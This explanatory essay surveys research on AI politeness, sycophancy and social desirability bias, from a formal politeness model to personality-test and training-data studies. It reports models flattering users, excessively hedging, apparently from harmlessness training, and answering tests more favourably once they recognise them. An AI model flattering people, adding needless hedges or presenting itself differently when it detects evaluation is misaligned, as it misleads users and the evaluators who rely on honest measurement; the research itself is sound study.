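*Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) turns ideas about face into a mathematical model that predicts which words a speaker will choose. In its running example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann, who knows a lot about poems, how it was. Ann privately rates it from zero to three hearts. She can only answer that it was or wasn't terrible, bad, good or amazing.

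The model begins with a listener who takes words literally and has no idea beforehand how good the poem is. To simplify, suppose "bad" fits poems worth zero or one heart equally well. On hearing it, this listener gives each of those ratings a probability of one half. Ann can then value a phrase $w$ in two ways. Its informational utility is the logarithm of the probability that the listener assigns to her true rating $s$. Its social utility is the number of hearts the listener expects on average, because Bob would rather have written a good poem. If $\phi$ is the share of her concern that goes to informing Bob, the phrase is worth

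$$U_1(w) = \phi \ln P_0(s \mid w) + (1-\phi)\,E_0[\text{hearts} \mid w]$$

where the subscript 0 marks the literal listener's beliefs.

Say the poem deserves one heart, and "not terrible" fits one, two or three hearts equally well. "Bad" then scores $\ln(1/2) = -0.69$ for information and 0.5 for kindness, while "not terrible" scores $\ln(1/3) = -1.10$ and 2. The two phrases are worth the same when $\phi$ is about 0.79. If Ann gives kindness more than about a fifth of the weight, "not terrible" wins. (Yoon and colleagues used fuzzier word meanings, which they measured with a separate group of people, and subtracted a small cost for longer phrases.)

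Bob may suspect that Ann is just being nice. The model therefore includes a second, more sophisticated listener, who works backward from Ann's words to both the quality of the poem and her $\phi$. If she says "terrible", he can conclude that the poem was bad and that she wasn't trying to please him. If she says "amazing", either the poem was good or she was flattering him, and he cannot be sure which. Ann can anticipate all this and choose her words partly for what they will lead Bob to think of her. Yoon and colleagues call the value of a phrase for this purpose its presentational utility, and the complete formula is

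$$U_2(w) = \omega_{\text{inf}} \ln P_1(s \mid w) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,E_1[\text{hearts} \mid w] + \omega_{\text{pres}} \ln P_1(\phi \mid w) - C(w)$$

The subscript 1 marks the beliefs of the suspicious Bob, and $C(w)$ is a penalty for longer phrases. The three weights $\omega$ add up to 1 and set how much Ann cares about informing Bob, pleasing him, and appearing to be a certain kind of speaker. The parameter $\phi$ is the balance of honesty and kindness that she wants Bob to see in her, whatever her real balance is. She chooses each phrase with a probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha U_2(w))$, so she usually, but not always, chooses the best phrase, and a larger $\alpha$ makes her choose it more often.

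The presentational term formalizes self-presentation. In the model, a speaker who wants to seem kind exaggerates praise, and one who wants to seem honest prefers blunt negative phrases that nobody could mistake for kindness. A speaker who wants to seem both honest and kind favors phrases like "not terrible". Such phrases reveal little about a bad poem, but they show that the speaker cares about Bob's feelings and won't call the poem good.

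Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people in the United States. Each read 12 scenarios and chose what the speaker would say if she wanted to be informative, kind, or both. When the work was bad and the speaker wanted to be both, participants used more negations such as "wasn't terrible" than for either goal alone. The complete model explained 97% of the variation in their choices. A version without self-presentation explained 92%, and one with only information explained 83%. Even after a penalty for its extra flexibility, the complete model fit the data at least 50,000 times better than the next best version.

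These are the weights that fitted people's choices best:

| Goal given to the speaker | Informing | Pleasing | Self-presentation | Projected $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Be kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Be both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Self-presentation had the largest weight under every goal, although nobody had told participants that the speaker wanted to look good. Even people told only to inform chose words as if they cared how the speaker came across. The exact weights depend on the model's assumptions and on an artificial menu of eight phrases.

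Yoon and colleagues suggest that culture could affect the weights in this model, the value people put on a good rating, and the balance of honesty and kindness that listeners expect beforehand. The listener's expectations seem especially relevant to assistants. If Bob comes from a place where people praise everything, he will discount "amazing" heavily, while someone used to sparing praise will take it at face value. Yoon and colleagues also describe how a whole group could become overly critical because its members all want to seem informative. They tested only Americans, so these ideas remain suggestions.

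### Fitting the model to assistants

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, gave assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI much the same task as Yoon's participants. The assistants chose from the same eight phrases, and the speaker's true opinion ranged from one to five stars. In some scenarios, the model had to say what a third person would say. In others, it took the speaker's place or was addressed as an assistant. Murthy and colleagues then estimated the weights that best explained the assistants' answers and compared them with the human participants' weights.

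With no goal specified, the assistants' choices leaned toward informing, especially among models that reason at length before answering. Their projected $\phi$ was about 0.2 higher than that of models that answer at once. This default is surprising given assistants' reputation for flattery, but choosing one phrase for a character with a known opinion is very different from replying to a hopeful bakery owner.

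Instructions had large effects on the assistants and smaller effects on people. When told to be informative, the assistants projected much more concern with information than people did under the same instruction. When told to make someone feel good, they shifted sharply, putting less weight on informing and more on self-presentation. A line in a system prompt can therefore change an assistant's tact more than a similar request would change a person's, and a company that wants a kinder-sounding assistant may not need to retrain it.

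Murthy and colleagues suggest that answers under the feel-good instruction show what sycophancy looks like in the model. The assistants projected kindness and put a high weight on self-presentation and little on informing or pleasing the listener. The weights describe patterns of choice rather than motives, which limits how well they can distinguish flattery from kindness. Because they add up to 1, a rise in one also forces the others down. Murthy and colleagues propose testing the idea on language models that developers have deliberately trained to flatter.

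To find out where an assistant's balance comes from, they also fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta. They tuned each model separately on two sets of preference data. UltraFeedback contains ratings by AI models and emphasizes following instructions and telling the truth, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. They also compared PPO, which optimizes the assistant against a reward model, with DPO, which trains it directly on the recorded choices. They tested all eight combinations at intervals during training.

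The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. Training on UltraFeedback increased the weight on informing, while HH-RLHF increased the weight on pleasing. But with either dataset, models trained from Qwen still put more weight on informing and less on self-presentation than those trained from Llama. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model may matter more than the preference data or the training method, and they note that Christian and colleagues found something similar in reward models.

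The "base models" here are ones that Alibaba and Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, which shaped their manners before the experiment began. The lasting difference could therefore come from that tuning as well as from the text the models first learned from. The training method also mattered. PPO drew all the models to a projected $\phi$ of about 0.7, whereas DPO took Qwen almost to 1 and left Llama closer to a balance. Each run made only one pass through the preference data, so a developer who trains for longer could perhaps override more of the starting model's habits.

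### What assistants write when they choose their own words

A choice of eight phrases leaves out most of what people do to be polite. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, began with the same kind of multiple-choice test, then asked 156 people in the United States and Britain to write in their own words what the speaker would say in scenarios like Bob's. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B answered the same scenarios. Another 156 people from the same countries then compared pairs of answers.

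The judges preferred the model's answer to the human one in 66% of trials. They preferred it most often when the speaker's goal was to be informative (about 72%) and least often when the scenario specified no goal (about 58%). Answers given without a specified goal are closest to an assistant's default manner, so the 66% figure probably overstates how much these judges would like that manner.

Zhao and Hawkins sorted the polite expressions in all 1,248 answers into Brown and Levinson's categories. Two AI models proposed the labels, and the researchers checked and corrected them by hand. Both people and models used more positive politeness when the work was good. People also dropped much of their negative politeness, since praise hardly needs hedging. The models kept more of theirs and used more formal praise, such as "excellent" and "fabulous" where people wrote "awesome" and "great". For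 bad work, the models often gave a compliment followed by a suggestion. For example, one wrote that it loved the effort put into a worthless poem, then commented on the poem's rhythm and flow.

The overall difference in strategies was statistically clear but modest. It doesn't explain the judges' preferences, because the answers they chose and the ones they rejected used nearly the same mix of strategies. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that some judges ignored the speaker's goal and true opinion and picked whichever answer sounded nicer. If so, the 66% partly reflects a preference for pleasant wording, which raters who judge answers for training could share.

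The labels are open to some doubt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, ran their own AI labeler on 135 of these answers, and its labels matched Zhao and Hawkins's on 70% of them. It missed 13 of the 14 answers labeled as off record. Li and colleagues think this is because the original labelers knew the speaker's real opinion, so they could recognize a hint in a remark like "It was interesting". This problem mainly affects hints, so it casts less doubt on the finding about negative politeness.

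### Too cheerful and too cautious

Users tend to complain that assistants are too cheerful, while Zhao and Hawkins found that they hedge too much. A reply can have both faults, as in "What a wonderful idea! You might perhaps want to consider whether the rent could be included." Users mostly object to praise for work that doesn't deserve it, and the excess negative politeness was clearest when the work was good.

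The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting exuberance. Zhao and Hawkins told the models to be as concise as possible, which would cut most opening flourishes. They also asked what a character would say to an acquaintance, so the models were writing dialogue rather than responding as assistants. All three models date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them. Tone is one of the things developers adjust most readily.

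The models hedged good news more than American and British writers did, which complicates the charge that assistants are simply American. Critics of Brown and Levinson have often associated negative politeness, which respects other people's autonomy, with English-speaking countries, so an assistant's hedges could be as much an Anglo-American habit as its enthusiasm. But copying how people in those countries talk wouldn't alone explain the extra hedging. Zhao and Hawkins suggest that training against harmful answers made the models overcautious. The models' formal vocabulary would also fit a professional or customer service style, which differs from ordinary speech in any country. No one has yet tested either explanation directly.

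An assistant's courtesy also depends heavily on the situation. Li and colleagues had AI agents, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, play Werewolf, a party game in which players accuse one another of being secret killers. The agents made 88% of the remarks that threatened another player's face "bald on record", meaning without softening them. The setup may have encouraged this, since the software set the content of each remark, such as a suspicion about a certain player, before putting it into words. But bluntness is also normal among people playing Werewolf. When Li and colleagues rewrote remarks to be more polite, the other agents did not trust the speaker more.

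The studies of assistants' politeness described here all used English, where one can count hedges and compliments, and a sentence like "today is Saturday" has none. In Japanese, an assistant has to choose a level of politeness even for that sentence, ending it with the plain *da*, the polite *desu* or the very formal *de gozaimasu*. A developer's taste for warmth in English doesn't determine which ending it uses, so the choice must come from elsewhere, such as Japanese training text or the preferences of Japanese-speaking raters. A researcher could study this by varying who is asking, say a schoolchild or a company president, and having native speakers judge whether the assistant's endings suit the relationship. The request and its level of formality would need to stay the same, because otherwise the assistant might only be matching the politeness of the prompt.

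## What personality questionnaires show about assistants

To learn how assistants describe themselves, researchers have given them personality questionnaires from psychology. The model rates the accuracy of statements such as "I make friends easily" on a numerical scale, and researchers score the answers as they would a person's.

Recent assistants describe themselves favorably on these tests. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports GPT-5's average scores over 20 runs of the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, next to averages for people:

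| Trait | GPT-5 | People | Difference in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.69 | 3.98 | +1.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.69 | 3.55 | +1.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.10 | 3.18 | −0.1 |
| Agreeableness | 4.27 | 3.66 | +0.8 |
| Neuroticism | 2.11 | 3.04 | −1.1 |

On personality questionnaires, GPT-5 scores as more curious, dependable, kind and calm than most people, but only about as outgoing. In *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, Cadei and Internò (2025) collected published scores for 31 models released between 2020 and 2025. They found that newer models scored higher on conscientiousness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, with no reliable change in extraversion.

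A flattering profile may be accurate, since an assistant really might never lose its temper. Researchers who want to detect social desirability bias therefore look for answers that change with the circumstances in which the questions are asked.

### Answers that improve when the test is recognizable

The best-known experiment of this kind is now a few years old. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight models a 100-item Big Five test in batches of one to 20 questions. Each batch began a fresh session, so the model could not see earlier questions. A single statement could come from anywhere, but 20 together are plainly a personality test. GPT-4's average scores changed as follows (the changes do not match the scores exactly because of rounding):

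| Trait | Change in human standard deviations | Change in points | One question at a time | 20 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 1.42 | +0.96 | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Openness | 1.40 | +0.77 | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Agreeableness | 1.20 | +0.77 | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 1.11 | −0.85 | 2.87 | 2.02 |
| Extraversion | 0.89 | +0.73 | 3.00 | 3.74 |

Scores on every trait moved toward the end that Salecha and colleagues classed as desirable, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations. A change that large would move an average person above about 88% of other people.

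All the other models moved in the same direction. When the number of questions asked at a time rose from one to ten, the average change was 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2, 0.29 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.48 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.98 for Llama 3 and 1.06 for GPT-4. Larger and more recent models generally changed more.

GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 were also better at recognizing the test. Given five random questions and asked where they came from, these models identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test, its answers to single questions became about as flattering as when it saw five at once. This is the most informative result in the study, because the prompt contained only one question and its length could hardly account for the change.

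The effect was about as large when Salecha and colleagues paraphrased the questions, so the models were probably not reciting memorized answers. It also changed little when they reordered the questions or varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

Agreeing more as the list gets longer could also change a model's scores, but it would raise neuroticism on statements such as "I worry about things", and GPT-4's neuroticism fell. Salecha and colleagues also reworded the whole test in each direction. The average change was 0.76 points when agreement always meant more of the trait, and 0.37 when negations reversed every item. They concluded that agreement could not be the whole explanation. It may not even explain the gap between the two versions. If it did, the change on the standard test should have been about halfway between them, because that test mixes both wordings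 and the effects of agreement should largely cancel out. Instead, the change was about 0.8 points. The negations themselves may have made the change smaller in the reversed version.

The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 described itself more flatteringly once the prompt revealed a personality test. It doesn't show which self-description, if either, matches how GPT-4 normally talked to users.

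### Whether newer models do the same

The closest replication, *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026), tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1 in April 2025 on health questionnaires about anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. Each model answered as a random member of the public and received either one question at a time or the whole questionnaire at once. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers described a significantly healthier person when the model received the whole questionnaire. GPT-4o mini's average depression score, for example, fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27.

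Both exceptions involved drinking. GPT-4o's answers hardly changed, and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when it saw the whole questionnaire. O'Malley also points out that a longer prompt does more than reveal the test. For instance, it may lead models to answer in a more clinical style, and models may give noncommittal answers near the middle of the scale when they see a question without context. GPT-4's scores on single questions in the earlier experiment were also fairly close to the middle, and its extraversion score was exactly 3.00. But noncommittal answers can't explain O'Malley's drinking results, because on single questions the GPT-4o models reported very little drinking and the o1 models reported a lot.

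Later models can produce a flattering profile on request. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities, once answering honestly and once trying to make a really good impression. On ordinary rating scales, all nine models' scores moved in the socially desirable direction on all five traits, and all 45 changes were statistically significant.

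Okada and colleagues then had the models choose between statements that were about equally desirable, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", so that choosing one over the other would not make a model look better. With this format, only four of the 45 changes remained significant.

Because the models were instructed to fake, these results show that they can identify which answers look good, but not that they shift toward those answers without being told to. The evidence that the spontaneous shift persists comes from the four models in O'Malley's study, all from one company and since replaced. The shift is likely in the assistants of late 2026 but unproven.

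### Whose approval the models have learned

The direction of GPT-4's change does not show whose approval it reflects. The test was in English, and most people in most places would rather be dependable than careless. The human standard deviations came from *The Big Five Across Socioeconomic Status* (Hughes, Costello and colleagues, 2021), a large online study of how personality relates to education, income and occupation. Dividing by them changes the units but does not show who approves of the answers.

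Extraversion would be the most revealing trait, because its appeal seems to vary most between cultures. GPT-4's extraversion score changed by 0.73 points, about as much as its openness and agreeableness scores did. Extraversion changed least in standard deviations, mainly because people differ more from one another in extraversion, so the divisor is larger. That smaller figure is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 had learned a standard in which being outgoing matters less. The people in Hughes and colleagues' study had also taken a different questionnaire from the models.

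Researchers do not even agree on which end of the trait is desirable. Salecha and colleagues and Okada and colleagues count extraversion as desirable. Cadei and Internò's index of social desirability bias subtracts it, along with neuroticism:

$$\text{SDB} = \frac{(O + C + A) - (N + E) + 2}{5}$$

Each letter is a Big Five score rescaled from 0 to 1, and adding 2 and dividing by 5 keeps the index in the same range. A model that describes itself as more outgoing therefore scores as less eager for approval. Researchers who decide in advance which end of a trait is desirable have already assumed part of the answer to whose standard the model follows.

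Training seems to affect extraversion less than some other traits. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six models trained only to predict text with versions tuned to follow instructions. The tuned versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, but not reliably more or less extraverted. This counts somewhat against the idea that tuning teaches models to describe themselves as stereotypically outgoing Americans, though a comparison of six pairs could easily miss a modest change.

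The broad trait may also hide differences between its parts. For their matched pairs, Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each statement was for an adult, from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable):

| Statement | Desirability |
|---|---|
| Remain calm under pressure | 9.00 |
| Cheer people up | 8.68 |
| Make friends easily | 8.07 |
| Am the life of the party | 6.47 |
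| Don't talk a lot | 4.98 |

These two models rated friendliness highly, exuberance as only mildly positive, and quietness as almost exactly neutral. So if an assistant is exuberant in conversation, that is probably not because the underlying model rates exuberance among the best human qualities.

The two models' ratings correlated at .99 with each other. On a separate set of 100 English trait words, each model's ratings correlated at .95 with people's. This is weak evidence of where the models' standard came from, because a list with enough words like "kind" and "cruel" would produce a high correlation in almost any country. Okada and colleagues warn that desirability depends on culture and that anyone using the method elsewhere should collect new ratings.

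A less direct clue comes from *The Personality Trap*, in which Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models completed English personality questionnaires and asked them to invent the people behind the answers. About 99% of the people GPT-4o invented were white, and across five models they tended to be young, educated and Western. Models that invent Western respondents might also apply Western ideas of a good answer, but the study didn't test this.

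### The dispute over giving models human tests

These findings all assume that personality tests are valid for models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that comparing models with people, like comparing two countries, requires measurement equivalence, meaning that the test measures the same trait in the same way in both groups. Without it, GPT-5's lead of 1.6 standard deviations in conscientiousness might not reflect a difference in conscientiousness.

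Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that the tests do not measure the same thing in language models as in people. Models often agreed with opposite statements, such as that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. People average about zero on a measure of this tendency, and a respondent who always fully agrees scores 4. GPT-4 scored 0.6, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each scored 1.5. When the models played a range of characters, their answers also did not group into five separate traits the way people's do.

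The most thorough critique separates a model's trait from its response bias, a lean toward one end of the scale whatever the statement says. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the answer of model $i$ to statement $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the middle of the scale, $\theta_i$ the trait, $b_i$ the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ random error. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for ordinary statements and −1 for reversed ones. Take a model with a neuroticism of 4 and a bias of 0.5 on a five-point scale. Leaving error aside, it answers "I worry about things" with $3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5$ and the reversed "I keep my cool" with $3 - 1 + 0.5 = 2.5$. Half the difference between the answers is 1, which puts the trait one point above the middle. Their average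 is 3.5, which gives a bias of 0.5.

Among about 21,000 people, those who agreed more with the worried statements agreed less with the calm ones, with a correlation $\rho$ of −.82. Across 56 models the correlation was +.68, so models that agreed more with one kind also agreed more with the other. In Meyer and colleagues' statistical model, response bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the differences between respondents. For neuroticism that share was 9% in people and 84% in models, and across the Big Five it was 9–16% and 81–90%. Most of the models were open, with at most 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and five of them gave the same answer to every statement. The ten proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4, were less biased, but their profiles still depended more on the choice of statements than the average person's did.

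Meyer and colleagues argue that social desirability cannot explain this bias, because a model trying to look good would deny worrying and claim to keep its cool. That is right, but their percentages describe differences between models, so they cannot reveal a good impression that all assistants share. If all 56 models rated their agreeableness at 4.4, the trait would account for none of the differences between them and response bias would account for all of them, even though every model was giving a flattering answer.

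Meyer and colleagues' results contain some evidence against shared flattery, since most models' trait estimates were near the middle of the scale. But they asked each personality question in a fresh session, the condition in which GPT-4 had also given middling answers. The change that Salecha and colleagues measured is also less vulnerable to response bias, because they compared a model with itself, and subtracting one score from the other removes any constant bias.

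Another objection is that the answers are unstable. In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a set of tests several times over about six weeks, asking it to pretend not to be an AI. Its answers varied widely and would have suggested low self-esteem in a person, although its conversation seemed upbeat and helpful. Early assistants did not always describe themselves favorably.

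Newer studies also find gaps between self-description and behavior. Han and colleagues gave 12 tuned models tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty about their own confidence, and readiness to give in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between self-rated traits and task behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. The largest Qwen model did better, at 82%. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-rated agreeableness but barely changed how often they gave in.

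*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on a test of sexism, yet wrote recommendation letters for women that dwelt on qualities such as a "warm and generous spirit". In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026), Prama, Beauregard and colleagues had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits and matched the results to fictional characters. The closest matches for the proprietary models included Data from *Star Trek* and Janet from *The Good Place*, both courteous artificial helpers. Prama and colleagues contrast these self-ratings with known faults: models make things up despite claiming to be precise, and flatter their users despite claiming to be kind.

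Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) make the main defense of the tests in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They tested 18 models and concluded that scores were reliable and valid for some of them under specific prompts. The evidence was stronger for larger models and those tuned to follow instructions. They could also steer a model's personality in a chosen direction. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), the traits a model reported after such steering could predict how it performed on other tasks.

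The two sides disagree less than they seem to. According to the review, Serapio-García and colleagues established validity by assigning the models different identities. A questionnaire can accurately record a role specified in the prompt, as Okada and colleagues also found, and still measure little when the prompt gives no role. The choice of task matters too. Salecha and colleagues note that Serapio-García and colleagues found the link with writing tasks, which are closer to an assistant's manner than a card game about risk.

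A model's answers to a personality questionnaire are a form of self-presentation, whether or not they predict anything else. They can therefore show which qualities the model claims when prompted to describe itself. They are a poor substitute for its ordinary replies, since few users ask an assistant to rate its own agreeableness.

### A test that could identify the standard

To find out whose idea of a good impression a model has learned, researchers need statements that people in one country find more desirable than people in another do. Two statements from Okada and colleagues' list might work. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated "Get excited by new ideas" and "Rarely get irritated" as almost equally desirable, at 8.33 and 8.32. European Americans and people in Hong Kong differ in how much they value excitement and calm, so they might not rate the two statements equally.

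Suppose, with invented numbers, that Americans rate the excited statement 8.5 and the calm one 7.5, while people in Hong Kong do the reverse. Both statements then average 8 across the two groups. If a model has to choose the statement that makes the better impression, with no audience specified, its choice will match one group's ratings or the other's. It cannot agree with both statements, so agreement bias has no effect. Swapping their order would show whether the model always picks the first. A few dozen such pairs would show whether its choices consistently match the same group's ratings.

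Researchers could analyze ordinary ratings in a similar way. Let $A_j$ and $B_j$ be the average desirability of statement $j$ in two countries, and let $\Delta_j$ be how much more strongly a model claims it when the test is recognizable. One would then estimate

$$\Delta_j = a + b\,\frac{A_j + B_j}{2} + g\,(A_j - B_j) + e_j$$

Here $a$ is a change common to all statements, $b$ is the pull of what both countries approve of, $g$ is the lean toward country A, and $e_j$ is error. If the model's standard gives weight $w$ to country A and $1-w$ to country B, it values a statement at

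$$wA_j + (1-w)B_j = \frac{A_j + B_j}{2} + \left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(A_j - B_j)$$

so $g = b(w - \tfrac{1}{2})$, and therefore $w = \tfrac{1}{2} + g/b$. With $b = 0.2$ and $g = 0.1$, the weight is 1 and the model follows country A alone. With $g = 0$ it is one half, and the model favors neither. The experiment by Salecha and colleagues in effect found that $b$ is positive. It could not estimate $g$, because it had no ratings from a second country.

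The test would need ratings from many countries, because a model whose answers match American ratings better than Hong Kong ones might match Canadian or Brazilian ratings even better. Researchers could then check which country's ratings best predict the model's answers to new statements. The statements would also need measurement equivalence, meaning that they measure the same thing in each country. The desirability ratings from 34 countries described earlier could supply candidates, but few of those ratings were related to cultural practices, so suitable statements may be scarce.

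A neutral baseline may also be hard to find. Social scientists often get franker answers from people by hiding the purpose of a question inside a short story. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* with eleven models in English and German, asking, for example, whether a described worker's wage was fair. The models still gave socially desirable answers, and this tendency was strongest in the tuned models. The forced choices avoid this problem because they need no neutral condition.

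People could also use the same statements to rate an assistant's ordinary replies. Without knowing which model wrote a reply to the bakery owner, they could judge whether the writer seems excited by new ideas or hard to irritate. If a model's choices on the questionnaire favored one country's standard but its replies did not, the questionnaire would be measuring what the model has learned about personality tests, and the model's default manner would need another explanation.

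## What the training text contributes

A language model can pick up an idea of what a good adviser sounds like before anyone rates its answers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Knowing what sort of person is speaking makes the next words easier to predict, so training on text probably teaches a model which qualities go together in the people who wrote it.

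One can write the model's prediction as a mixture over kinds of speaker:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, k)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $y$ a possible continuation and $k$ a kind of speaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training text contains two kinds of business adviser. Effusive advisers open with praise 60% of the time and reserved ones 10% of the time. If the two are equally common, the model opens with praise 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35% of the time. With three effusive advisers for every reserved one, it does so 47.5% of the time. In that second case, after the model opens with praise, the probability that the speaker is effusive rises from 75% to 0.45/0.475, or about 95%, and the model will continue with whatever else effusive advisers tend to write.

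On this view, later training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers. Lu and colleagues found some of those fragments when they pushed two models trained only on text toward the internal activity typical of finished assistants. Asked to continue "My job is to", both models described supportive professionals such as therapists and consultants more often than they did without the push, and a religious or spiritual purpose much less often. In many places people take their troubles to a priest, so this is a fairly particular picture of a helpful person. The experiment shows which associations the text had made available, but because the push came from finished assistants, the text alone might not have favored them.

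Such associations form early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) located internal directions for four character traits in OLMo-3, an openly documented model, after 0.22% of its text training. It also found that such directions could still largely steer models after later tuning. Which texts produce them is still an open question.

### Which languages and genres dominate

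English is usually the largest single language in the training text, but its share varies widely. *MrBERT* (2026) gives a full count for a model that analyzes text rather than writing answers. About 67% of its 6.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) were English, 9% Spanish, and 3% each German and French, and all the languages listed are European. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a much smaller mixture that follows common practice, with 36.9% English web text, 33.4% web text in 30 other languages, 16.1% math and 13.6% computer code. English makes up just over half of the web text, while the other languages average about 1% of the whole mixture each.

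Companies disclose less about the assistants that most people use. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets its minimum contents. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names English, Chinese, French and Spanish as examples of widely spoken languages in the data, and Basque, Breton and Korean as examples of languages with lower volumes, but gives no percentages. OpenAI describes the data for GPT-6 Astra as multilingual.

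Many developers have published no summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by January 2026. After enforcement of the disclosure requirement began that August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39, only one from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. There is therefore very little published information for comparing the text behind American and Chinese assistants.

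A developer's nationality is a poor guide to where its training text comes from. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose developers wanted it to be good at Korean. About 70% of its 12.5 trillion training tokens came from Nemotron, a set of public datasets from the American chipmaker Nvidia.

Genre may matter to an assistant's tone as much as language does. Anthropic says the web pages it collected for Claude Opus 5 include technical documentation, reference sites and math sites. The English web text in the common-practice mixture comes from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of pages selected for educational value. People who write reference works and lessons tend to sound calm and sure of their facts in any language. An assistant's composure could therefore come from textbooks rather than from a national character, though exuberance is harder to explain this way.

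The training text also contains more and more writing by assistants. Anthropic lists among its training data text generated by language models, including its own unreleased ones, and chats from users who allowed their use. One of the Nemotron datasets in Motif 3's training data has "SFT" in its name, short for supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which models are trained to imitate example answers. A model "trained only on text" may have been trained on a good deal of assistant prose, and some of what looks like the influence of human writing could come from the style of earlier assistants.

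### Experiments that change the text

Some small models show what text can do without any ratings. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a model from scratch on nothing but Classical Chinese, including histories, Confucian classics, Buddhist sutras and poems. They then counted stock expressions of doubt and humility in its output and in that of older English and Japanese models that had also had no training on ratings:

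| Model | Training text | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | Classics, histories, sutras | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| English (four sizes of GPT-2) | Web pages linked from Reddit | 2.7–5.7% | 3.7–4.7% |
| Japanese (three sizes of rinna) | Wikipedia and other web text | 0–0.7% | 0–0.7% |

The Chinese model used humbler language on questions it could answer. Chen and colleagues trace this to a polite convention in the old texts, where an official would write "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer. The model had learned self-deprecation as a form of politeness unrelated to actual doubt.

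The Japanese models hardly ever hedged, although Japanese speakers have a reputation for modesty. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Wikipedia, whose encyclopedic style contains little hedging in any language. A model trained on Japanese text does not necessarily learn how Japanese people present themselves in conversation, because most of that behavior does not appear in an encyclopedia.

The counts are crude. They combine polite formulas with plain statements of ignorance. The Japanese figures rest on ten questions, and the Chinese ones come from successive snapshots of a single training run. The models are tiny by current standards. Still, the contrast between the Chinese and Japanese models is large, and it fits the genre of the training text better than any stereotype about East Asia.

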